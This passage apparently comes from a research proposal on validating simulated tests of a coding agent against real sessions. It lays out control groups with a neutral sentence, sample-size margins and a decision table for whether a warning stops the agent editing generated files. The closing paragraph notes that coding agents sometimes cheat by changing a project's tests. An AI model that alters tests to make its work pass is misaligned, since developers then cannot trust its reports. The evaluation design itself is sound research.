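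For the simulated half, the researchers would use the same model, coding software and settings, and the same program to check which files changed. They could start with copies of the real projects and requests, and let a language model play the developer. Then they could repeat the experiment with invented projects, like those in safety audits. If the warning had the same effect in the copied projects as in real use, but a different effect in the invented ones, the invented material would be the likely cause of the difference.

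The experiment also needs a third group of sessions as a control. In these, the notes would include a true but irrelevant sentence as long as the warning, such as one about the format of the project's documentation. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a similar control, a neutral sentence cut to the length of the note it replaces, so that the amount of text can't explain the result. The warning's effect is the difference between sessions with the warning and sessions with the neutral sentence. Comparing sessions with the neutral sentence to sessions with no added text shows whether the agent reacts to any addition.

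A fourth group could borrow an idea from Singh and colleagues and put the warning in the user's request. If the agent responded equally to a warning in the request in the simulation and in real use, but responded to one in the notes only in real use, the problem would probably be how the simulation presented the notes. Researchers could also check the record to see whether the agent had opened the notes.

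The margin depends on what the company wants to use the simulation for. Suppose it wants to choose between differently worded warnings and doesn't care about differences of less than 5 percentage points. If the agent edited generated files in 30 per cent of sessions with the neutral sentence and 10 per cent with the warning, the company would need at least about 1,000 real sessions of each kind, however many simulated runs it added. With a 10-point margin it would need only about 260 of each, but a simulation could pass even if the warning had little more than half its real effect there. Nubank's trials were much larger than either, so the experiment is realistic for a company with many users, though probably not for a university.

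Besides fixing the margin, the choice of sessions and the analysis, the researchers should decide in advance what each result would allow the company to do:

| Result | What the company could do |
|---|---|
| The warning's effects agree within the margin, and the neutral sentence has no effect in either setting | Use the simulation to compare similar warnings, for this model and this kind of project |
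| The effects clearly differ by more than the margin | Stop using the simulation to estimate this effect, and check whether the agent read the notes and whether the tasks were alike |
| The interval extends both inside and outside the margin | Draw no conclusion, and collect more sessions |
| The neutral sentence changes behaviour only in the simulation | Distrust other cue effects there, since the agent may react to any added text |
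| The warning has no effect in real use | Choose another cue |

If the simulation passes the test with generated files, the next cue to remove should be closer to misconduct. An obvious choice is a user's request not to change a project's tests, because coding agents sometimes cheat by changing them and the developer can easily undo the damage. If the simulation got the effect of that request badly wrong, its earlier success would be no reason to trust its results on cheating.
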